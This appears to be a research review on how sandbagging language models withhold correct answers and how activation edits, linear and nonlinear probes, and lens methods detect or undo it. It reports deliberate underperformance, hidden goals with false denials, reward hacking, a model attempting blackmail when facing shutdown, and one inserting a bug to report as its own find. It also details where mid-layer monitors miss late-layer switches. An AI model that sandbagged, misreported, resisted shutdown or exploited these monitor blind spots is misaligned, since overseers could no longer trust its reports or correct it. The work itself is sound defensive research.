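Testing the rule requires an estimate of both limits. For the last write, Tan and colleagues used the layer that wrote most strongly onto the axis. For the commit, they removed the axis from the stream and compared distances between questions:

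$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\text{average distance between questions given the same letter}}{\text{average distance between questions given different letters}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the stream holds no trace of the chosen letter. A lower ratio means questions with the same letter have begun to cluster. The estimated commit is the layer where the ratio falls most in one step. Like the definition of the hard decision layer, this one finds a layer in any model, even one that settles gradually. In the 10 runs where the locked model always gave the same letter, there were no different letters to compare, so the researchers used the honest run's ratio.

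### Two runs, one wide window and one empty

The table shows four of the 33 runs that were not circuit-broken. An edit "works" if it recovers at least 70% of the lost accuracy. The last column gives recovery on held-out questions from editing one layer, which the researchers chose using separate questions.

| Run | Strongest write | Estimated first commit | Layers where one edit works | Recovery |
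|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, password | 15 of 32 (47%) | 22 (69%) | 11 to 19 (34% to 59%) | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 24 of 28 (86%) | 24 (86%) | none | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, password | 9 of 28 (32%) | 19 (68%) | none | −0.02 |
| Mistral-7B, password | 30 of 32 (94%) | 19 (59%) | 30 (94%) | 1.00 |

The Llama run broadly fits the causal model, since the strongest write comes well before the commit and an edit works at nine layers in a row. But the edit worked from layer 11 to layer 19, while the rule predicts success from layer 15 to layer 22. Under the rule, edits at layers 11 to 14 should have failed because layer 15 had not yet made the strongest write. They probably worked because layer 15 amplifies a signal that earlier layers have begun to write, and removing that signal leaves little to amplify. Edits stopped working three layers before the estimated commit,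 perhaps because the model's choice of letter forms over several layers.

In the first Qwen run, writing continued up to layer 26 of 28 (93%), two layers past the estimated commit. The rule predicts that no single edit will fully restore accuracy in this case, and the best one recovered only 0.44. Editing five layers raised that to 0.76, and editing every layer in the upper two-thirds of the stack raised it to 0.95. These results would be expected if several late layers both renew the signal and act on it.

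The other two runs contradict the rule as the researchers measured it. In the second Qwen run, the strongest write came ten layers before the estimated commit, but a single edit failed at every layer tested. In the Mistral run, the strongest write came eleven layers after the estimated commit, but a single edit restored all the lost accuracy.

### How late the withholding signal can come

A single edit worked in 28 of the 33 runs, and the median recovery across all 33 was 0.96. When Tan and colleagues reused the same axes and layers on questions from another science test, the edit worked in 25 runs, and the median recovery was 0.82. The layer with the strongest write was a good predictor of the layer where an edit worked best (correlation 0.84). In the median run, the best layer to edit came one layer after the strongest write.

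The estimated commit layer was a poorer guide, since the edit still worked at later layers in 13 of the 28 successful runs. The ratio may detect a letter that the model favours at that layer but that later layers can still replace.

In 27 of the 33 runs, the strongest write came at 57% of depth or earlier. In the other six it came between 79% and 94%, in the last third of the stack. Depth could also vary widely between models that differed only in the random seed. In the five Mistral models with a password lock, the strongest writes were at layers 10, 12, 27, 27 and 30 of 32 (31%, 38%, 84%, 84% and 94%). An auditor who had found the signal in one of these models could not have assumed it would be at the same depth in another.

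The three late Mistral runs are some of the best evidence that late layers can determine an answer. A single edit worked only at layers 27 and 28 (84% and 88%) in two of them and only at layer 30 (94%) in the third. In that third run, at most two layers remained after the edit, yet changing one number corrected almost every wrong answer. The information needed for the right answer must have been in the stream by then, and the remaining layers gave the right or the wrong letter depending on that number.

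The withholding may have begun before layer 30. The trigger (the missing password) is in the prompt, so earlier layers may have detected it and stored it in another form. In that case, a single edit to the axis in the middle layers would fail because a later layer could write the signal again. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could predict the withholding from the middle layers. They also did not try edits in the first third of the layers, so some of the windows may open earlier than they appear to.

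### Organisms that change the whole state

The edit failed at every layer in all 15 circuit-broken models, with a median recovery of 0.02. When the password is missing, each layer in a wide middle band of these models changes the whole vector. Tan and colleagues argue that each of these layers writes the withholding signal and moves towards the answer in the same step, so no edit can be made between the two. Editing the upper two-thirds of the layers at once did not help either.

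Ordinary training can produce something similar by accident. In one Mistral model with a plain password lock, the clustering ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over fifteen layers, with small writes throughout. Even editing every layer tested recovered only 0.16.

The circuit-broken models still had the ability. The researchers showed this by running the password through the model and saving its keys and values, the vectors that attention heads use to find and copy information from earlier tokens. They then inserted these at every layer while the model processed a prompt without the password. Recovery was 1.00 for both kinds of password lock in all three base models. Tan and colleagues prove that this must happen, apart from rounding errors, because later tokens receive exactly what they would have received if the password had been in the prompt. The result is therefore little evidence of where the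 withholding takes place. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well as the right one, which is more useful for an auditor to know.

### Larger models and longer answers

Tan and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored only which answer letter had the highest logit. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the same team applied this kind of edit at five selected layers in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy in every model, while the same edit along a random direction recovered almost nothing. They also let four of the models write their answers freely, and recovery was just as high.

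The edit has to move the coordinate far enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply at around 60% of the way and then levelled off, so the lock behaves much like a threshold. Setting the coordinate to zero, a common way to remove a direction, leaves it below that threshold. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this recovered only 6% of the lost accuracy, while the full edit recovered 94%. A direction may therefore matter even if ablating it has little effect, because the ablation may have left the coordinate on the wrong side of the threshold.

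Results were less consistent when the answer was longer than a letter. In three programming models, the edit recovered 92% to 105% of the lost ability to write working code. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39%, and applying the same edit to the unlocked model lowered its score by 22 percentage points. Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to withhold correct answers in free-form text. In three of four usable runs, no edit restored accuracy while keeping the text fluent. They found that the suppression was spread over many generated tokens, so these models have no single answer position where one could look for the switch.

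Testing only short answers can also miss damage to the model. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy on a circuit-broken model organism released by another group when Le and colleagues compared only the answer letters. But much of the model's text was incoherent when it wrote freely, and real recovery was 35%.

The coordinate also detects sandbagging, but only the kind used to find the axis. An axis fitted on school science questions distinguished locked from honest runs on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity with an AUROC of about 1.0. With an axis from a model whose sandbagging had a different origin (a prompt instead of fine-tuning, for example), the AUROC averaged 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, and ranged from 0 to 1 between runs. The axes for the different kinds were nearly perpendicular. A monitor built from one kind of sandbagging model may therefore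 fail on another, even if it reads the right layer.

### Attention heads that change together

The axis summarizes the whole stream at one layer but doesn't show which components produce the change. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for groups of attention heads that behave differently when a model sandbags. In their main tests, they instructed four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer correctly or incorrectly.

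They recorded every head's output at the last prompt token on 400 MMLU questions. Two heads counted as linked if their outputs varied together strongly enough to be among the top 25% of all pairs. The researchers then sorted the heads into communities, groups with many links among themselves, using only honest runs. For each head $i$, they calculated $k_i$, its number of links within its own community divided by the number of other heads in the model, and measured the change

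$$\Delta_i = k_i^{\text{sandbagging}} - k_i^{\text{honest}}$$

On average, links within communities became 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points less common under sandbagging, in all four models and with all four methods of finding communities. Rewording the honest instruction changed the average by at most 0.24 points, so a change of wording alone does not explain the drop.

Niyigaba and colleagues then zeroed the heads that had lost the most links, but only at the last prompt token. Accuracy under the instruction to sandbag rose from about 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from about 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Zeroing the same number of random heads left accuracy in both models close to its original level. Across all the models and methods, honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

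The most informative control for depth used random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. On average, these recovered less accuracy than the selected heads in all 16 combinations of model and method. In a larger test on Mistral-24B, three versions of the method raised accuracy by 12 to 18 points, while random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 1 point. The effect therefore depends on which heads are chosen within those layers. Niyigaba and colleagues do not report which layers contained the selected heads, so the heads could have been early or late.

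The ablation moved the residual stream towards its honest state, along a direction found in much the same way as Tan and colleagues' axis, so the two methods may be acting on the same signal. But Niyigaba and colleagues say they have not shown that the change in links causes sandbagging. The ablation was much less effective against trained sandbagging. In password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models, it added at most 1.4 points to what two simple prompting methods had already recovered.

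### Auditors who do not know what to look for

All of these methods start from a known contrast between honest and sandbagging behaviour, or an approximation of it, and an auditor usually has neither. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of them. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and train probes, and it classified one model correctly. In the second phase, it could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two correctly.

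Both sandbagging models came from the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task by imitating a weaker model, while Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity exercises that required software tools. The blue team trained probes to detect deception at a middle layer (layer 32, or 40% of the way through) and at the final layer. It relied mostly on the final layer because it feared that the red team had fine-tuned only the last few layers.

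Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised at both depths, so a monitor at 40% of depth could have detected it. But the blue team had little confidence in its probes and declared Cedar the only model it would deploy. The probes did not catch Oak. After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These gave some signal for Cedar at the final layer and a weaker one at the middle layer, but missed Oak at both. Reading a later layer therefore wasn't enough to expose Oak. Two depths are also too few to locate the switch in either model.

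Probes had other problems besides depth. The red team had trained Oak and one of the harmless models to use double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the deception probes. (The next section covers the limits of probes more fully.)

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored performance much more effectively. It raised Cedar's accuracy on reasoning tasks from 75% to 92%, slightly above its score with the trigger. The researchers found after the game that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity exercises from 28% to 64%. But it also raised a harmless model's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

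Taylor and colleagues caution that training a behaviour directly into a model lets it skip reasoning that a real case might require. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out when to do so and how to avoid suspicion. That reasoning could make the model easier to catch, or help it resist attempts to restore its performance. Le and colleagues also did not test sandbagging that arises without anyone installing it. These experiments therefore show at what depth a withholding signal can appear, but they are weak evidence about where it would appear in a model that developed the behaviour on its own.

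The blue team's fear about the last few layers is the hardest case for a mid-layer monitor. If someone fine-tuned only those layers, the vectors at layer 32 of 80 would be identical to the original, honest model's for any given prompt. A probe there might detect the trigger or the correct answer, but not the new rule that turns one answer into another. In a longer answer, the words already written could give the monitor more evidence, but a one-letter answer would not. Taylor and colleagues do not describe any of their five models as altered in this way, so the game did not show whether the final-layer probe would have caught such a model.

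## What a monitor on intermediate layers can miss

When a model is fine-tuned only in its last few layers, the middle-layer vectors still determine its answer, because the altered layers compute only from those vectors. But a probe trained on the original model contains no information about how the altered layers use them. Whether behaviour is hidden therefore depends on how well a particular monitor can predict it from the layer it reads.

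### What one layer determines

Suppose a monitor stores the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at every token so far. The remaining layers have no other input, so these vectors fix the probabilities for the next token:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = F_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

Here $F_\ell$ is all the layers after $\ell$, followed by the final normalization and the unembedding. It includes any late component that reverses an answer or changes the model's confidence through the normalization. Only the random sampling of a token from the output probabilities happens outside $F_\ell$.

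The monitored layer determines the next-token probabilities, but so does the prompt, and reading a prompt doesn't tell anyone how a model will respond to it. The layer can lack the result of a computation that later layers have yet to do. A monitor that could always predict that result would have to compute what $F_\ell$ computes, which may mean running the rest of the model.

The equation also uses the vectors at every position, while many probes read the vector at only one. In the persuasion experiments, for example, a probe at the last token in layer 10 of 32 (31% of depth) would have missed information already present at other tokens.

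The equation covers only the current text, so what the model would do with a different prompt may leave no trace. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version recommended a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997. With free-tier users, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a threshold with 2% false alarms the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

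The fine-tuned model behaves like the original with free-tier users, so the goal may not have been active at any layer in those conversations. Similarly, for another version, trained to underperform at maths, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 on the model's denials, but 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. A monitor at another depth would probably not have helped in either case.

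### Two readable features and their product

Information can also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Suppose a model answers a question with two options, A and B. At mid-depth, its residual stream contains two features. The first, $a$, is +1 if A is correct and −1 if B is correct. The second, $b$, is +1 if the model will answer honestly and −1 if it will withhold the correct answer. The output depends on their product:

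| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (A is correct) | +1 (honest) | +1 | A |
| +1 (A is correct) | −1 (withholding) | −1 | B |
| −1 (B is correct) | +1 (honest) | −1 | B |
| −1 (B is correct) | −1 (withholding) | +1 | A |

A linear probe can read $a$ or $b$ with 100% accuracy. But if the four cases are equally common, a linear probe trained to predict the output scores 50%. Reversing the signs of both features leaves the output unchanged, so for any pair of weights, the opposite pair has the same training loss. The loss is convex, which means that a probe halfway between the two, with both weights at zero, does at least as well. Such a probe gives every case a probability of 50%. (Someone could choose weights by hand that get three of the four cases right, but no linear probe gets all four.)

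A nonlinear probe that multiplies the features scores 100%. So does a linear probe placed after the model has computed the product, which takes only two neurons in one MLP:

$$ab = \max(a+b,\,0) + \max(-a-b,\,0) - 1$$

When the features agree, one of the two neurons outputs 2 and the total is 1. When they differ, both neurons output 0 and the total is −1.

The failure is harder to notice if withholding is rare. Suppose the model answers honestly 99% of the time. A linear probe can predict the output with 99% accuracy by reading $a$ alone, and all its errors fall on the 1% of cases where the model withholds the answer. The probe would look excellent if judged by overall accuracy. A probe trained to read $b$ would detect the withholding at the same layer, but only if its developers had labelled examples of withholding.

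Hollinsworth and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes in SHADE-Arena, a realistic setting where an AI agent uses software tools to do an ordinary job. In some runs, the agent is also instructed to complete a hidden side task, and the probes had to identify the steps that served it. The researchers counted earlier steps in the same runs as harmless, which makes it harder to score well only by recognizing the instructions. The table shows results for Kimi K3, the model on which the probes differed most. All four probes read the same six layers.

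| Probe | Tokens read | Use of the six layers | Trainable numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | A separate probe for each, with scores averaged | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP | One | A separate probe for each, with scores averaged | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | The last user and assistant turns | All together | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | The last user and assistant turns | All together | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

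The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe measures how pairs of features vary together from token to token. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers.

Replacing the linear probes with nonlinear ones raised the AUROC by 0.05. Reading more tokens and combining the layers raised it by another 0.04. Probe size doesn't explain this second gain, because the MLP probes have the most trainable parameters. But on the other larger models, all four types of probe scored within 0.05 of one another, so a linear probe reading a single token could find most of the information the probes used. These models therefore probably don't usually represent sabotage as a pure product like the one in the example.

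### How much can happen after the monitored layer

Behaviour can also hide when a monitor correctly reads the leading answer but later layers replace it. The architecture limits how complex that replacement can be. If the monitor reads layer 24 of 32, eight layers remain, each with one attention step followed by one MLP, so the model can perform at most 16 more sequential steps before it produces the token.

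Later tokens do not extend this limit by themselves. An attention head in layer 29 can read what layer 28 wrote at an earlier token, so a late signal can pass from token to token without returning to the middle layers. But each transfer moves the signal up at least one layer, so it soon reaches the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call depth and token order "the transformer's two time dimensions". A longer computation has to pass through the text the model writes, because the chosen token is the only result that returns to the first layer.

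In one experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions from a range of middle layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's score on GSM8K maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They think writing down intermediate results reduces the model's need to hold them internally.

With a limit of 16 steps, a model probably couldn't form a complicated plan entirely in its late layers, but it could still implement a simple switch, because one MLP is enough to multiply two features. In one of the sandbagging models, a single number at layer 30 of 32 (94% depth) still determined whether the answer was right or wrong.

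Behaviour is also harder to hide in longer outputs, because each generated token is fed back into the first layer. Suppose the late layers of a coding agent determine the first word of a harmful command. At the next step, the early and middle layers process that word along with everything before it. As the command grows, a mid-layer monitor has more evidence of what the agent is doing, regardless of which layers determined the first word.

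After each action in SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then fill in "Yes." and "No." in turn and compare the probe's scores. The researchers supply both answers, so the model's late layers cannot influence the exchange by choosing different words. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, another set of agent tests, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions.

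Those AUROC differences are small, but the probes had a larger advantage at a low false-alarm rate. At 1%, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did from reading the transcript.

This second limit does not apply when a single token decides the outcome. If the whole output is a letter or a one-word approval, the user receives it before the middle layers have processed it, so a warning from the monitor at the next step comes too late to stop it.

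An operator could hold back the answer, run it through the model again and check it before releasing it. Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that this can work. They selected MMLU questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts, then added a hint that sometimes made it choose a different answer. The written answer didn't mention the hint, and the researchers removed the reasoning. In the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe almost perfectly identified the answers that differed from the model's original choice.

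The model's own scores for "Yes" and "No" after a follow-up question did about as well as the probe, so in these models the probe added little to asking the model. The earlier layers had also processed the hint, so the result may not carry over to a model altered only in its last few layers. In such a model, the probe would work only if the middle layers computed from the question and the letter that the answer was wrong.

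### Which layers probes read

Developers place probes at depths ranging from the middle layers, as in the arithmetic experiments, to the final layer, which the blue team relied on in the auditing game. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of depth, so their probes cover much of the last third of the stack but not its end. In a 32-layer model, the last reading would be at layer 29.

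All six layers contained a usable signal. The researchers planned to drop any layer whose linear or MLP probe had a training loss above 0.6, since a constant guess gives a loss of about 0.69. The highest loss in any model was 0.51. These losses were measured on the training data, so they don't show which layer worked best in new situations.

Averaging probe scores across layers can weaken a signal that appears late. Suppose a monitor averages six probes. The first five each give a 10% chance of deception, and the last, at 90% of the model's depth, gives a 90% chance. The average is 23%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 50%. A probe that combines the layers could learn that differences between them are suspicious, but it would need training examples in which deception causes those differences.

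The training data probably contain few examples of falsehoods that the last layers produce. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 transcripts, and other models or people had written almost all the text. The false statements were therefore almost always in the probed model's input already, and all its layers could process them. A probe trained this way learns to recognize falsehoods in existing text, which is different from predicting that the last layers are about to produce one. Training the model further can also make a probe's readings unreliable.

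The choice between middle and late layers may matter little for judging whether a claim is true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares truth probes at 50%, 75% and 100% of depth in nine models. Of 12 comparisons with the final layer, only one showed a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. In that comparison, the AUROC of a probe at half depth was 0.024 higher than at the final layer, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.049. If the 12 comparisons were independent and depth made no difference, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result.

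Adding a reading at the final layer therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on this task. As in the counting experiments, however, a probe for the truth would not necessarily detect a reversal.

Other properties vary more with depth, and a single "best layer" can be misleading. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts, including certainty, negation and moral value, through 35 models. At each layer, Henry measured how far apart two contrasting sets of texts were, relative to the spread within each set:

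$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

Here $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average vectors for the two sets, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the variance of a set summed over all the stream's dimensions.

The resulting curve often had several peaks, and Henry's method divided it into an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the curve for the order of events in time had one peak at layer 4 (17% of the model's depth) and a higher one at layer 12 (50%). The direction that separates the two sets can also rotate between layers, so a probe trained at one peak may not work at another. Henry notes that separation may decline in the final layers as the residual stream shifts towards representing particular output words.

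The formula counts variation in every dimension, including those unrelated to the concept, so a probe may do well at a layer where $S$ is low. The peaks still suggest that developers should test several depths for each property they want to monitor, instead of reusing the layer that worked for another.

### Reading words from the middle layers

A probe needs a labelled example of what it should find. The Jacobian lens lists words without needing labels, so auditors can use it to look for concerns they did not anticipate. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to scenarios from Anthropic's alignment audits of Claude models.

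In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. While the model was reading the emails about the affair, before it had written anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "scandal". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the situation as artificial.

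The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing from layers between 38% and 92% of depth. The model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180. The content of the middle layers therefore affected what the model did.

In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

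Two deliberately misaligned models provide a more systematic test, since the researchers knew what to expect. One had learned to exploit weaknesses in how its coding work was scored. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often listed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of that model's replies, but almost never for a comparison model without this training. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens found no sign of the problem. As with the Bird Labs model, the monitor seems to detect the unwanted disposition only when the prompt makes it relevant.

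The other model had learned to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, and to conceal this aim. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. The logit lens listed neither word at the same positions. The information was present at those layers, but an auditor using only the logit lens would not have seen it there.

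The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the directions it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can perform routine tasks without these directions, and suggest that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not need them either.

Their counts also leave out the last 8% of layers, where the lens mostly shows the next token and gives little information about why the model is choosing it. Omitting these layers makes sense in a search for motives, but their next-token readings would reveal a late change of answer.

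*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses the same range and tests the lens against a known label. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then used several monitors built from the original model to try to predict the sign from the fine-tuned model's internal state. All the monitors performed best just before the model began to reason.

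| Method | Median AUROC over four datasets |
|---|---|
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Best of 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's words | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a vector | 0.632 |

None of these methods is reliable enough for a monitor. Choosing the best version of each after seeing the results also makes the figures look better than they would on new data. The lens's AUROC ranged from 0.516 on one dataset to 0.821 on another.

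The failure doesn't show that the model hid its recognition in the last layers. These readings come from before the model had written any reasoning, and it may have recognized some of the tests only later. On two of the four datasets, the lens did better once the answer had begun, but those later readings include only responses in which the sign had not yet appeared, so they rest on fewer and less balanced examples. The lens scores also average over the layers from 38% to 92% of depth. Averaging could dilute a signal confined to a few of those layers, and the scores would miss a signal that appeared only after 92%.
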